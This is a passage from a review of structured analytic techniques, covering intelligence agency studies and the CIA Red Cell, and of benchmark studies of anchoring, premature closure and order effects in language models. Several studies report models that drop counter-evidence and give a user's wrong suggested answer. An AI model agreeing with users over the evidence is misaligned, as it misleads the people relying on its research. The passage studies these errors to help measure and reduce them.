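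The effect of early timing is the hardest to judge. In the German experiments, the disagreement was both genuine and present before the discussion began, so the results don't show how much of the benefit came from each. An experiment could separate them by introducing the same dissenter at the start for some groups and after a draft for others. Until someone does this, the case for early challenge rests on the plausible idea that people defend a conclusion harder once they have written it down.

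### From laboratory groups to analysts

These results are more relevant to analysts than the use of student participants suggests. Some of the studies used working managers, and *Individual Reasoning* (Spellman, 2011) reports that most reasoning errors appear in experts as well as novices and persist despite attempts to remove them. The hidden profile is also a fair model of intelligence work, where one agency may hold an intercept that another has never seen.

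The larger differences between the experiments and agency work are in the setting. A laboratory group meets once, for an hour or so, on a problem with a known answer. An analyst who contradicts a senior colleague has to keep working with that person, while a laboratory dissenter can leave when the session ends. Sincere dissent is therefore probably rarer in an agency than in experiments that arrange for it, which is a good reason to appoint a devil's advocate even if a sincere dissenter would be better.

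Dutch military intelligence has had a devil's advocate office since 2008. Claver's *The Devil's Advocate within Dutch Military Intelligence* describes a small standing office that reports to the director, has full access to information, reviews finished products and discusses its findings with the analysts. Claver, who holds the post, cites the research on authentic dissent in its support. The office is an unusual hybrid because its staff have a duty to challenge but can investigate a case properly and decide for themselves what is wrong with it. That is closer to Nemeth's several days of writing than to ten minutes of role-play. But the office reviews work only after it is finished, when analysts may be least willing to change their minds.

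## Evidence from inside intelligence agencies

A few researchers have read the agencies' own papers, surveyed analysts, and interviewed people who wrote for a red cell or received its memos, to get closer to real work than a laboratory allows. But they could not choose who used a technique or on which question.

### RAND's review of finished papers

Artner and colleagues interviewed managers, analysts and methods specialists in 2014 and found no agency that routinely tracked how often its staff used structured techniques. They also ran a pilot review of 63 finished papers to show how an agency could start to evaluate the techniques.

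| Papers | Number read | Used a structured technique | Used alternative scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long CIA assessments posted over two weeks in July 2014 | 29 | 6 | 3 |
| National Intelligence Council papers posted in July 2014 | 14 | 4 | 2 |
| Random sample of CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency papers on four topics, 2013 | 20 | 8 | 5 |
| **Total** | **63** | **18** | **10** |

The reviewers chose long CIA papers because the agency especially emphasizes the techniques and because analysts often call them too slow for short pieces. Even so, only six of the 29 papers used one. The reviewers could detect a technique only from a paper's text or a note on methods. Some analysts may have run an assumptions check without mentioning it, though the reviewers thought this unlikely for most of the CIA papers, since nearly all described their research design. None of the papers they describe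 used analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH).

The reviewers then judged the papers against the tradecraft standards in Directive 203. Both groups did reasonably well overall. Papers that used a technique did slightly better at separating assumptions from judgments and at arguing logically, and clearly better at considering alternatives. The others typically forecast a single outcome, in which current conditions or trends continued.

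The advantage on alternatives is less impressive because more than half of the papers with a technique used alternative scenarios, which contain alternatives by definition. Analysts can also think of alternatives without a named technique. The reviewers wrote that they saw no alternative hypotheses in papers without a technique, but they also described several National Intelligence Council papers that briefly discussed other outcomes without using one.

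The CIA paper built on a key assumptions check makes a better case for structured techniques. It identifies four assumptions beneath a widely shared judgment. For each one, it sets out the evidence on both sides, the gaps in the information, and what would follow if the assumption were wrong. It also records the analysts' confidence in each assumption, including dissenting views, and how much the conclusion depends on it. By contrast, one National Intelligence Council memo relied on a crucial assumption that the reviewers thought was open to challenge and should have been tested explicitly. The reviewers doubted, though, that a senior official who wanted one forecast would have had much use for the CIA paper.

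Analysts choose when to use a technique, and the papers they use it in probably have other advantages. One CIA paper used indicators, a list of observable signs that a situation is changing. The CIA wrote it in response to a specific request from senior policymakers, and it drew on statistical modelling and academic case studies. It presumably got more time and attention than a routine paper, and might have been broader even without the indicators.

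The reviewers did not check whether any forecast came true, and breadth can make a forecast worse. Suppose governments like the one in question survive the year 90 percent of the time. One analyst gives this government a 90 percent chance. Another has just written three vivid scenarios of collapse and gives it 60 percent. A common measure of forecasting error is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The average errors of the two analysts are

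0.9 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.1 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.09

0.9 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.1 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.18

so the analyst with the scenarios has twice the error. If such governments survive only 60 percent of the time, the errors are 0.33 and 0.24, and the analyst with the scenarios does better. Nobody can tell from the 63 papers which case is closer to the truth.

In Tetlock's experiments, developing scenarios made predictions less accurate. According to Artner and colleagues, Heuer and Pherson replied that scenarios aren't forecasts. The reviewers compare analysts to football scouts, who help a coach prepare for the other team and don't predict the winner. An official who has already thought about a coup may well be better prepared for one. But this benefit also needs evidence, such as whether officials who read the scenarios planned differently, which the pilot didn't cover.

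Artner and colleagues proposed larger reviews over longer periods, a survey of analysts across the agencies, and experiments with groups. To measure accuracy, they suggested going back to papers on factual questions that the agencies later answered, such as the properties of a secret weapon that a foreign army then used in battle. The agencies did not fund a continuation, leaving only a small sample that Artner and colleagues said could not support definitive conclusions.

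### What analysts report about their own work

For *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, Coulthart surveyed 80 analysts at one American agency and did 15 follow-up interviews. One analyst in three reported never using structured analytic techniques. Use was associated with training (Cramér's V = 0.41, where 0 is no association and 1 is a perfect one) and more weakly with a belief that the techniques were valuable (0.23). Coulthart found no significant link between use and time pressure.

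That last result is surprising, because nearly everyone in the RAND interviews mentioned the complaint about time. "There's no time" may partly be a polite way of saying that a technique isn't worth the time, which would fit the link with perceived value. But a survey of 80 people will usually miss an association weaker than about 0.2, so time pressure could still matter a little. The link with training is also hard to interpret, since analysts who like structured methods may seek out more training in them. At the European Union's intelligence analysis centre, most analysts had received some training in the techniques but made little use of them.

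Coulthart and two colleagues also ran a small survey of analysts at an American fusion centre, where different agencies pool information about threats. Coulthart wrote that most analysts think the techniques are useful, "just not for them." An agency that judged the techniques by asking staff whether they were valuable would therefore get an overly favourable answer.

Two British surveys examined how analysts approach their work, whether or not they use a named technique. Dhami and Careless (2021) summarise both in *Development and Content Validation of the Analysis Support Guide*. They divide analysis into six stages: establishing what the customer needs, planning, obtaining data, processing it, interpreting the results, and communicating the conclusions. They classed various strategies for each stage as deliberative or intuitive, then asked 113 analysts how often they would use each one.

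Analysts reported using deliberative strategies significantly more often than intuitive ones when establishing the customer's needs, processing data and communicating conclusions. There was no significant difference at the other three stages, which include planning and interpretation. These are among the riskiest stages, because analysts should identify hypotheses during planning and test alternative explanations during interpretation, which is what analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is for.

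Researchers have drawn different lessons from this survey. Dhami and Careless use it to argue that analysts need more guidance on critical thinking. Dhami and colleagues cite it alongside their findings on Dutch analysts, most of whom weighed evidence on both sides, as a sign that analysts think more carefully than the case for ACH assumes. Both arguments depend on what analysts said they would do, and few professionals like to describe themselves as relying on intuition.

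In the other survey, 144 British analysts arranged six activities, one from each stage, in the order they would do them. Only 16 percent gave the full logical order. Many left planning until late or skipped it, and many interpreted results before they had processed the data. The researchers defined the logical order themselves, and they accept that analysts may return to earlier stages on complex problems, so an unusual sequence isn't always a mistake. Training and experience made no difference to how well analysts did. In the survey of 113 analysts, they were also largely unrelated to the choice of strategy.

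Researchers who watched analysts work saw clearer signs of anchoring. Dhami and Careless describe a simulation by Emily Patterson and colleagues in which ten analysts searched a database of 2,000 mostly relevant documents. Each analyst opened four to 29 documents from a single search and relied heavily on one to four of them. They read the early documents more carefully, missed highly relevant ones, and made inaccurate statements as a result. Stoney Trent and colleagues watched four groups of ten military analysts during a training exercise and found that they were likely to fixate on one way of thinking about the problem.

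These studies were small and used simulated tasks, but the analysts in Patterson's study went wrong before a matrix could have helped. Someone who fills in an analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) matrix from four documents out of 2,000 can rate every cell fairly and still miss the answer.

### The CIA Red Cell

The CIA's Red Cell is a useful case because some of its readers and critics have talked about it publicly. The blog Isegoria reproduces part of an article on its origins by Micah Zenko, a researcher who interviewed more than 200 people for a book on red teams. The CIA's inspector general later found that the main group assessing terrorism had produced only one example of alternative analysis before the attacks of September 2001. Its analysts recalled that they "did not have the luxury to do so." The Red Cell, George Tenet's new team, deliberately included no terrorism experts. It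 wrote three-page memos with titles such as "How Usama Might Try to Sink the US Economy", and one person could approve them without other offices agreeing on the text.

Some senior officials read the memos. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Red Team*, a transcript of the book's launch event, Zenko says that Robert Gates, a former CIA director, and Stephen Hadley, a former national security adviser, told him they read every memo that reached them and that the memos made them think differently, even if only for a moment. Richard Haass, who chaired the event and had worked at the State Department after the attacks, said he read them every day. But Zenko added that the effect is often temporary, because people go back to their desks and their old ways of thinking.

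Other insiders saw less use in them. Philip Mudd, then deputy director for analysis at the CIA's Counterterrorist Center, didn't object to the content but always asked, "So what exactly do you want me to do with this?" The CIA has since tried to time the memos to the president's schedule, so that they arrive when an official is already dealing with the subject. Gates, Hadley and Haass described being stimulated by the memos, which doesn't show that the memos changed any decisions. Officials who stopped reading them are also less likely to appear in a book about red teams. At another launch event, also transcribed by the Council on Foreign Relations, Zenko noted a similar problem in business, where consultants who run red teams talk only about their successes.

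Proof that a memo had changed a policy would not show that the memo was right. Tenet wanted the team to provoke senior officials, and a speculative memo about what bin Laden might do contains no probability for a reviewer to score. A few correct memos would prove little. If a team writes 100 memos, each about an event with a 5 percent chance, about five of the events will happen even if the team has no special insight, and people will remember those memos. To score the cell fairly, a reviewer would need the full list of memos, a probability for each, and the forecasts that ordinary analysts made at the time.

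A red team can also be right and have no influence. The Federal Aviation Administration formed one in 1995 that repeatedly smuggled weapons and explosives past airport screeners. It reported the weaknesses, which nobody could dispute because the weapons had got through, but little changed. According to Zenko, a red team needs a boss who wants to hear from it.

An outside team may have its own slant. In 1976, hardliners in the Ford administration did not believe the CIA's view of the Soviet strategic threat and pressed for a second opinion. George H. W. Bush, then the agency's director, gave a panel of outside experts, known as Team B, access to the same intelligence, and they reached a much more hard-line conclusion. The panel's independence from the CIA's analysts was not in itself a reason to trust it more.

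### Comparison with the experiments

The Red Cell's experience fits the research on assigned advocates. Haass suspected that a team labelled a "red team" is easy to dismiss as a bunch of gadflies. Zenko agreed that the cell had become institutionalised and that people now assume it will think differently. Nemeth's participants seem to have discounted a devil's advocate for much the same reason. Role-play has a mixed record both in practice and in experiments. US Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East, has had staff who try to think like the Islamic State, but Zenko says commanders found the results neither very practical nor very useful. In Green and Armstrong's experiment, people who only imagined themselves in each party's role did little better than guessing.

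Structured techniques also seem to make reasoning more explicit. The RAND reviewers found assumptions easier to spot in papers that used an assumptions check, and the British analysts who used ACH were better at judging which evidence was useful. There was no evidence in either case that the techniques led to better answers.

The favourable RAND review does not clearly conflict with the discouraging experiments on ACH, because the two covered mostly different kinds of questions. All 18 papers in the review that used a technique dealt mainly with future developments, such as a country's political stability, whereas most of the experiments gave people a factual question and a fixed list of possible answers. Tetlock's experiments on scenarios are harder to reconcile with the review, because scenarios were the technique that analysts in the RAND sample used most.

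An agency could settle much of this with a randomized trial. It would assign comparable questions at random to analysts who must use a given technique and to analysts who work as they like, have both groups record probabilities, and score those probabilities when the outcomes are known. Collecting enough papers needn't take long. The CIA posted at least 29 long assessments in the two weeks that RAND sampled, and at that rate it would produce 85 papers for each group in about three months.

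## Whether language models anchor and settle too early

The analysts in Patterson's simulation relied on a few early documents out of 2,000 and missed better ones. A technique designed to prevent this would help an AI research assistant only if language models make similar mistakes. They might not, because a model has no reputation to protect and can read a long document in seconds. Researchers have looked for these mistakes in single questions that contain a misleading number, and in longer tasks where the model must find its own evidence.

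### Numbers that pull an estimate

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, put 100 questions to eleven models. In 60 of them, the model first had to say whether a quantity, such as the number of fjords in Norway, was higher or lower than a given figure, such as 2,500. It then had to estimate the quantity. The researchers repeated each question many times with a high figure and many times with a low one, and calculated an anchor index:

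anchor index = |median estimate after high anchor − median estimate after low anchor| / |high anchor − low anchor|

An index of 0 means the anchors had no effect, and 1 means the estimates moved as far as the anchors did. The buyers in the used-car example would score 0.5. People usually score between 0.4 and 0.6. The models' averages ran from 0.28 to 0.62, and six of the eleven fell within the human range or just above it.

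A shift like this isn't always an error. Someone who asks whether Norway has more than 2,500 fjords may have a reason for picking that number, so the number is a weak clue to the answer. The other 40 questions opened with plainly irrelevant numbers, such as a slot machine stopping on 114 before a question about the weight of a pelican. GPT-4o showed clear anchoring on 37 percent of the first kind of question and 13 percent of the second. The two smallest models did worse on the irrelevant numbers. Over all 100 questions, the share with clear anchoring ranged from 22 to 61 percent, depending on the model.

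Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, examined the probabilities that six small, older models assigned to possible answers. The prompts mentioned a roulette wheel that had landed on a low number, such as 10, or a high one, such as 65, and then asked what percentage of United Nations members belong to some group. The higher number mostly raised the probability-weighted average answer. Valencia-Clavijo warns that this doesn't show that models anchor for the same reasons as people.

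*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu and Feldman, 2026) found that models resist anchors when they are confident and remain susceptible when they are not, whether or not their answers are accurate. This is a problem for research assistants, because people tend to use them for questions that a model can't already answer with confidence.

### Whether more reasoning helps

In the tests by Huang and colleagues, the two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, anchored least. Those steps might help a model correct its first impression, but the two models also differed from the rest in many other ways. When the researchers told two ordinary models to think carefully, anchoring rose slightly. Asking them to set a standard for their answer before rethinking it cut one model's anchoring rate from 35 to 25 percent but did not lower the other's.

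In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) directly varied the amount of reasoning in 12,350 calls to seven models. The models answered 30 short management scenarios covering six biases. Each scenario had two versions that differed only in a detail that shouldn't affect the choice, such as a stray number. The model picked an option on a scale, and Kraishan measured how far its average choice moved between versions, as a share of the scale. A positive score means the choice moved in the same direction as people's choices do.

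Anchoring appeared in every model and scored 0.16, or a shift of 1.6 steps on an eleven-point scale. Reasoning models were no less biased than their non-reasoning counterparts, and bias did not reliably fall with more reasoning.

Kraishan's test of "more reasoning" was narrow. It set limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning and measured how many the models used. GPT-5.1 used about 117 under every limit above zero, and two other models often ignored the limit. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 used steadily more as the limit rose, and its average never passed 620. Much longer reasoning might still help, though these results give no evidence that it would.

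Telling the model to restate every number in the prompt before answering lowered anchoring on all five questions. The reduction was about a tenth of the anchoring effect and, with only five questions, fell just short of statistical significance (p = .057). The technique needs only one line of instructions, so it is worth testing on more questions.

A 2026 clinical evaluation, *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability*, also found that reasoning models did not consistently anchor less. DeepSeek's reasoning model anchored in 7 percent of cases, compared with 22 percent for its counterpart without reasoning training, but two other reasoning models, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4, had the highest rates, at 26 and 24 percent.

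### The same documents in a different order

A research assistant is more likely to encounter a misleading page at the top of its search results than an irrelevant random number. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) tests the effect of such pages using 1,000 small invented worlds, each with a question that has a known answer and 19 to 29 documents, typically 17 or 18 words long. The names are fictional, so a model can't answer from memory. The ten models tested had one tool for keyword search, which returned short extracts from up to three documents, and another for opening a document in full.

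One question was who directed a certain symposium in 2003. Three documents name Ines Ashdown, the correct answer, and two name Maren Morrow. The model's first search always returned one document for each name and one irrelevant document. Xiao and Yu changed only which name came first. They also separately tested the effects of unproductive earlier work and wrong suggestions from the user. The table gives the harm in percentage points.

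| Model | Misleading document first: more wrong answers | Same test with all the evidence supplied | Dead-end history: fewer changes of direction | Wrong suggestion from user: accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 0.5 | 6.7 | 15.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5 | 0 | 7.5 | none detected |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 0 | 8.0 | none detected |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 0 | 15.0 | none detected |
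| Claude Fable 5 | uncertain | 0 | not run | excluded |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | −1.0 | 3.6 | 43.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 0 | 5.0 | 42.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 7.5 | 63.5 | 34.0 |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 0 | 17.4 | 21.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 21.5 |

Putting the misleading document first raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 to 66 points in nine models. Fable 5 gave too many empty responses for a reliable estimate. When Xiao and Yu repeated the test under other rules for the search tool, the rate still rose for every model, but the size of the increase varied widely. For Opus 5, it ranged from 7 to 36 points.

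The models had only three tool calls in this test. A model that searched once and opened both relevant documents used all three and ended up with one document for each name. Declining to choose is then a reasonable response, and GLM-5 did so in 89 percent of trials. A model that does choose may be using position to break a tie, which is a milder fault than ignoring good evidence. But some models didn't open both documents. When the misleading document came first, Opus 5 left the correct one unopened in 142 of 200 trials and gave the wrong name in 43 percent of those. It never gave the wrong name in the 58 trials where it opened the correct document.

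When Xiao and Yu put all five relevant documents into the prompt, their order made a detectable difference only for Qwen3-Next. This suggests that the harm comes from searching, where an early result affects what the model reads next. But a model with all five documents can also see that three name Ashdown and two name Morrow, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of searching.

Other experiments did find order effects when the model was given the evidence. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), researchers placed the same piece of evidence first, fourth, seventh or tenth among neutral items, and in four models it moved the stated probability furthest when it came first. In *Elicitation Matters* (2026), a language model could reach different beliefs when the same evidence came in a different order, while a standard statistical model always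 reached the same state. Both studies measured degrees of belief, which can shift without changing the final answer, so they don't necessarily contradict Xiao and Yu.

The three-call limit doesn't explain everything either. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) allowed models up to 100 rounds of tool use on an invented internet of 15,476 articles, with one detailed but false article added at the top of the first search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1 to 18.2 percent, although it could still find all the true articles. The models rarely searched further when sources conflicted, and stayed highly confident when they were wrong. Because the false article was both extra evidence and the first result, the drop combines the effects of its content and its position.

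### Dead ends

In their second test, Xiao and Yu examined whether a model could recover from an unproductive line of search. For example, the question might ask which organisation a certain event's curator founded. One chain of four documents leads to the answer, but another, through the organising committee, does not. The researchers started the model with a record of ten searches along the second chain and counted how often it later searched in a productive direction.

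A long record might distract a model whatever it contains, so the experiment also included an equally long record of irrelevant searches. Qwen3-Next changed direction in every trial with no history, in 87 percent with the irrelevant history, and in 23.5 percent with the dead end. The dead end itself lowered the rate by 63.5 percentage points. The corresponding drop was between 3.6 and 17.4 points for seven other models, and MiniMax M2.5 showed none.

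Telling the model that the earlier work was its own, rather than a previous assistant's, made no detectable difference. In people, however, researchers attribute this kind of persistence partly to personal responsibility for the failing course of action.

### Three ways to miss the counter-evidence

In the last test, the user suggests a wrong answer ("I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure") and asks the model to check. Three documents support each candidate, but the correct candidate has better sources, since contemporary first-hand records name that person and only later records name Corvane. Six models lost 15 to 44 points of accuracy. The researchers recorded which documents each model found and opened to see where it went wrong.

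Some models often missed the counter-evidence when they were given a suggestion. GPT-5.6 Luna's searches returned at least one document against the wrong candidate in 76 percent of trials without the suggestion, but in only about 20 percent with it. The share of its queries that contained the suggested name rose from 14 to 79 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the same pattern. The assistant in the hospital example could have gone wrong in this way. Part of the effect may come from the search tool, which matches words. A search engine that matches meaning might have returned more balanced results.

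Documents with counter-evidence appeared in Qwen3-Next's results in 66 percent of trials, down from 76, but the model opened one in only 26 percent, down from 58.

When Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 answered wrongly, they had usually opened the counter-evidence first. After opening it, GLM-5 still gave the user's wrong answer a quarter of the time, compared with 1 percent when the user had suggested nothing. For MiniMax, the rate was 45 percent with the user's suggestion and 23 percent without it.

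Errors on more realistic documents divide in a similar way. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) sorts 3,273 errors by AI agents that searched document collections. In 36 percent of them, the agent had the wrong document. In 29 percent, it had the right page but gave the wrong answer, and this kind made up a larger share of the errors by stronger models.

A user's suggestion could mislead a model through confirmation bias or because models tend to agree with users, and Xiao and Yu's design can't separate the two. When models had to state their own hypothesis before searching, accuracy changed little, except that GLM-5 improved by 9.5 points. But a guess about an invented person is arbitrary, so we can learn little from this about hypotheses a model finds plausible.

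Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, came closer to that case. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly from memory, put its wrong answer back into the conversation, and supplied passages containing the right one. One model, Nemotron, lost 16.1 points of accuracy when the earlier answer was stated confidently and 32.9 points when the user insisted on it. So although supplying all the evidence nearly removed Xiao and Yu's order effect, it doesn't remove the influence of an answer already in the conversation.

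Pagadala and colleagues also let two models search. Showing 20 results per search instead of five raised the models' chance of finding the key document by 8.6 points but barely changed accuracy. The models often didn't open the key page even when it was listed first. Putting the decisive passage in the prompt, rather than a neutral one, raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron. In 19 of 51 such trials, Nemotron kept searching until it ran out of calls and gave no answer, which is the opposite of settling too early. These search trials used only about 25 questions per model.

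### Telling a model to look for counter-evidence

Xiao and Yu then tried two one-sentence instructions on six models that had received a wrong suggestion. The first was to "explicitly search for evidence against your current leading hypothesis", and the second was to open at least one source for each candidate the model had seen. The table shows the change in percentage points compared with no added instruction.

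| Model | Seek counter-evidence: opened it | Seek counter-evidence: accuracy | Read both sides: opened counter-evidence | Read both sides: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +34.0 | +30.0 | +20.0 | +16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 | +40.0 | +21.0 | +21.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | +22.5 | +23.0 | +4.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 | +30.1 | +0.5 | +11.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 | +4.0 | −12.5 |
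| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

The instruction to seek counter-evidence worked best for models that had failed to find or open such evidence. It recovered nearly all the lost accuracy for GPT-5.6 Sol. Reading both sides helped less, probably because it covers only the candidates a model has already seen and so does little when the model's searches return only one side.

MiniMax opened more counter-evidence under both instructions and became less accurate. GLM-5 opened hardly any more, but its accuracy rose 30 points, more than it had fallen after the wrong suggestion. The instruction must therefore have changed how GLM-5 weighed documents it was already reading, or how often it committed to an answer. A developer who judged the instruction by counting opened documents would have wrongly rated it a small success for MiniMax and useless for GLM-5.

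Xiao and Yu tested the instructions only when the user was wrong. Correct suggestions generally helped the models, by up to 30.5 points, and an instruction to argue against the leading hypothesis might undo some of that gain. Another trial could test this in the same worlds by combining the instructions with correct suggestions.

### Settling early in research and diagnosis

Longer tasks give a model more chances to revise its conclusions, but also more ways to settle on one too early. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, six days for each, and thousands of dollars of computing. One agent planned to spend 42 hours exploring three methods, but it tested the first, saw some positive results, and settled on it after five hours. The other committed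 to its main finding 40 hours earlier than planned. The researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results.

The agents had also settled early in pilot runs, so the researchers told them to explore for 48 hours before writing. A second copy of the model could waive the rule if it judged the exploration sufficient, and the agents settled early anyway. AI reviewers later pointed out many of the flaws the human reviewers found, but the agents responded by adding caveats. A repeat on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written the work.

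The agents also gave up on hypotheses too early. They began with their most ambitious idea, dropped it after a small, weak experiment, and moved on to a safer one. ACH could make this worse, because its scoring favours hypotheses that nobody has tested.

A larger study from medicine, *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026), tested 32 models on 20 difficult blood-cancer cases. The models had to request test results one at a time over three rounds and give a diagnosis after each round. They requested 7.5 items on average in the first round and 1.8 in the last. In the last round they obtained only a quarter of the available information, which included genetic results that determine treatment. Models that obtained more of the information were more accurate (a correlation of 0.69).

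Of 323 first diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right, 212 (66 percent) were still not fully right at the end. Braitsch and colleagues call this anchoring, which is too simple an explanation. About half of the correct first diagnoses also got worse, mostly because the last round required a precise genetic subtype. A model that answers "leukaemia" throughout may be imprecise rather than stuck on its first idea. The differences between models are more informative. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its early errors, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14.

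Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, removed the correct option from multiple-choice medical questions and told five models they could abstain. On average, the models picked one of the remaining options about 70 percent of the time. A prompt that encouraged abstention cut this to 48 percent, though one model, Grok 3, also became less accurate on questions that had a correct option. When open-ended questions lacked necessary details, the models answered too soon in 73 to 96 percent of cases if the symptoms did not sound urgent, and in 5 to 36 percent if they did.

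Answering too soon seems to reduce accuracy. In *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), a test of psychiatric diagnosis, models were more accurate when they waited until they had enough information. Models may also be more likely to answer early on harder cases, so the comparison doesn't prove that waiting caused the higher accuracy. An instruction about abstaining helped only a little.

Running a model several times and checking whether the answers agree can miss early settling, because a model can behave consistently and still be wrong. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, ran an older model, Llama 3.1 70B, ten times on each of 100 questions that required searching. It got 64 questions right every time and 23 wrong every time. The runs that behaved alike had largely read the same documents. Telling the model to commit to a strategy made its behaviour more uniform but no more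 accurate.

### How these errors compare with human ones

Numeric anchors affect models much as they affect people, and the effect is similar in size. Order effects look less alike. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports that people sometimes give more weight to earlier information and sometimes to later information, whereas the experiments on models described here mostly found an advantage for whatever came first.

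Other familiar biases were reversed in Kraishan's scenarios. People tend to choose differently when the same outcomes are described as gains or as losses. The models' answers also changed, but in the opposite direction, by about a third of the scale. The confirmation bias results leaned toward a reversal too, but they came from five questions and could be chance. Models may have learned to avoid textbook biases and now overcorrect when one appears in a short scenario. Learning this wouldn't help when the bias enters through the wording of a search query, as it apparently did for GPT-5.6 Luna. A developer who tests a model with classic psychology questions could therefore miss the errors that matter in research.

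The reasons for stopping early may also differ. Al Essa and colleagues, in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, gave medical students a misleading clue early in a case, late in the case, or not at all. Students who saw the clue early spent less time on the case. The researchers conclude that premature closure follows from confidence in an early hypothesis, and stress lack of knowledge as a reason people are susceptible. Norman (2026), in *The stories the data can tell*, adds that there is little evidence that teaching people about biases reduces those biases.

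Braitsch and colleagues attribute their models' errors mainly to a failure to seek information, not to missing medical knowledge. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) points out that a model can express low confidence and answer anyway, because its training favours giving a response. Asking such a model how sure it is would reveal its low confidence but wouldn't make it keep looking, so the paper proposes measuring confidence separately from the decision to answer, ask for more information or abstain.

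## Tests of the techniques in language models

Xiao and Yu tested one-sentence instructions based on a single idea from the techniques, looking for counter-evidence, which helped some models and hurt others. Developers can also write whole procedures into a model's instructions for it to follow in order. Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of this in *Before the Action*, evaluating 15 models on a benchmark they built called HypoArena.

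### Twelve techniques on 988 cases

Each HypoArena case starts from a document that experts wrote after reaching a conclusion, such as a US government accident report, a company's account of an IT failure or a journal article. One AI agent rewrote the document as a description of what people knew beforehand, leaving out verdicts and causal explanations. A second agent checked the draft for leaks of the conclusion and sent it back if it found any. The tested model then read the description and proposed hypotheses worth investigating, with evidence for each. The cases cover three scientific domains (biomedicine, machine learning and social science, with 625 cases) and three analytical ones (company finances, IT failures and accident investigations, with 363).

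Each model did the cases twice. In the baseline mode, it answered in a single pass. In the other, it chose from 12 techniques adapted from Pherson and Heuer's handbook and ran its choices in sequence, passing the result of each to the next. The 12 techniques include an assumptions check, devil's advocacy, brainstorming, a premortem, and ACH, which favors the hypothesis with the least inconsistent evidence.

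Another model, Seed 2.0 Pro, judged the hypotheses. It read a case and two anonymous sets of hypotheses and chose the better set, then judged the same pair again in the opposite order. A statistical model converted the wins and losses into ratings centred on 1500. The judge also marked each answer separately out of 5. The table shows how the techniques changed both measures, with the ratings averaged by type of domain.

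| Model | Baseline rating | Change, all domains | Change, scientific | Change, analytical | Change in mark out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 1308 | +88 | +33 | +144 | −0.06 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1435 | +26 | +10 | +42 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 1578 | +19 | −34 | +72 | −0.03 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1578 | +9 | −12 | +29 | −0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1645 | +7 | +4 | +11 | +0.04 |
| GLM-5 | 1474 | +7 | −7 | +22 | −0.11 |
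| GPT-5.4 | 1623 | +6 | −11 | +24 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1405 | +6 | −12 | +24 | −0.12 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 1502 | +3 | −31 | +36 | −0.10 |
| Qwen 3.6 Max | 1511 | 0 | −18 | +18 | −0.06 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 1433 | −5 | −40 | +29 | −0.11 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1358 | −28 | −35 | −21 | −0.13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1488 | −39 | −69 | −10 | −0.07 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1537 | −44 | −54 | −34 | −0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1643 | −58 | −101 | −15 | −0.08 |

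The techniques' overall effects ranged from a gain of 88 points to a loss of 58 and averaged almost exactly zero. Kimi K2.5 went from winning 12 percent of its comparisons to 21 percent, while Opus 4.6 fell from 72 percent to 57. A model's performance without the techniques did not predict whether they would help it (rank correlation −0.10).

The type of domain mattered much more. In the scientific domains, 12 of the 15 models did worse with the techniques, and the average loss across all 15 was 25 points. In the analytical domains, 11 of the 15 did better, and the average gain across all 15 was also 25 points, or 16 without Kimi K2.5. The techniques had a more favorable effect in the analytical domains for all 15 models, including the four that did worse with them in both.

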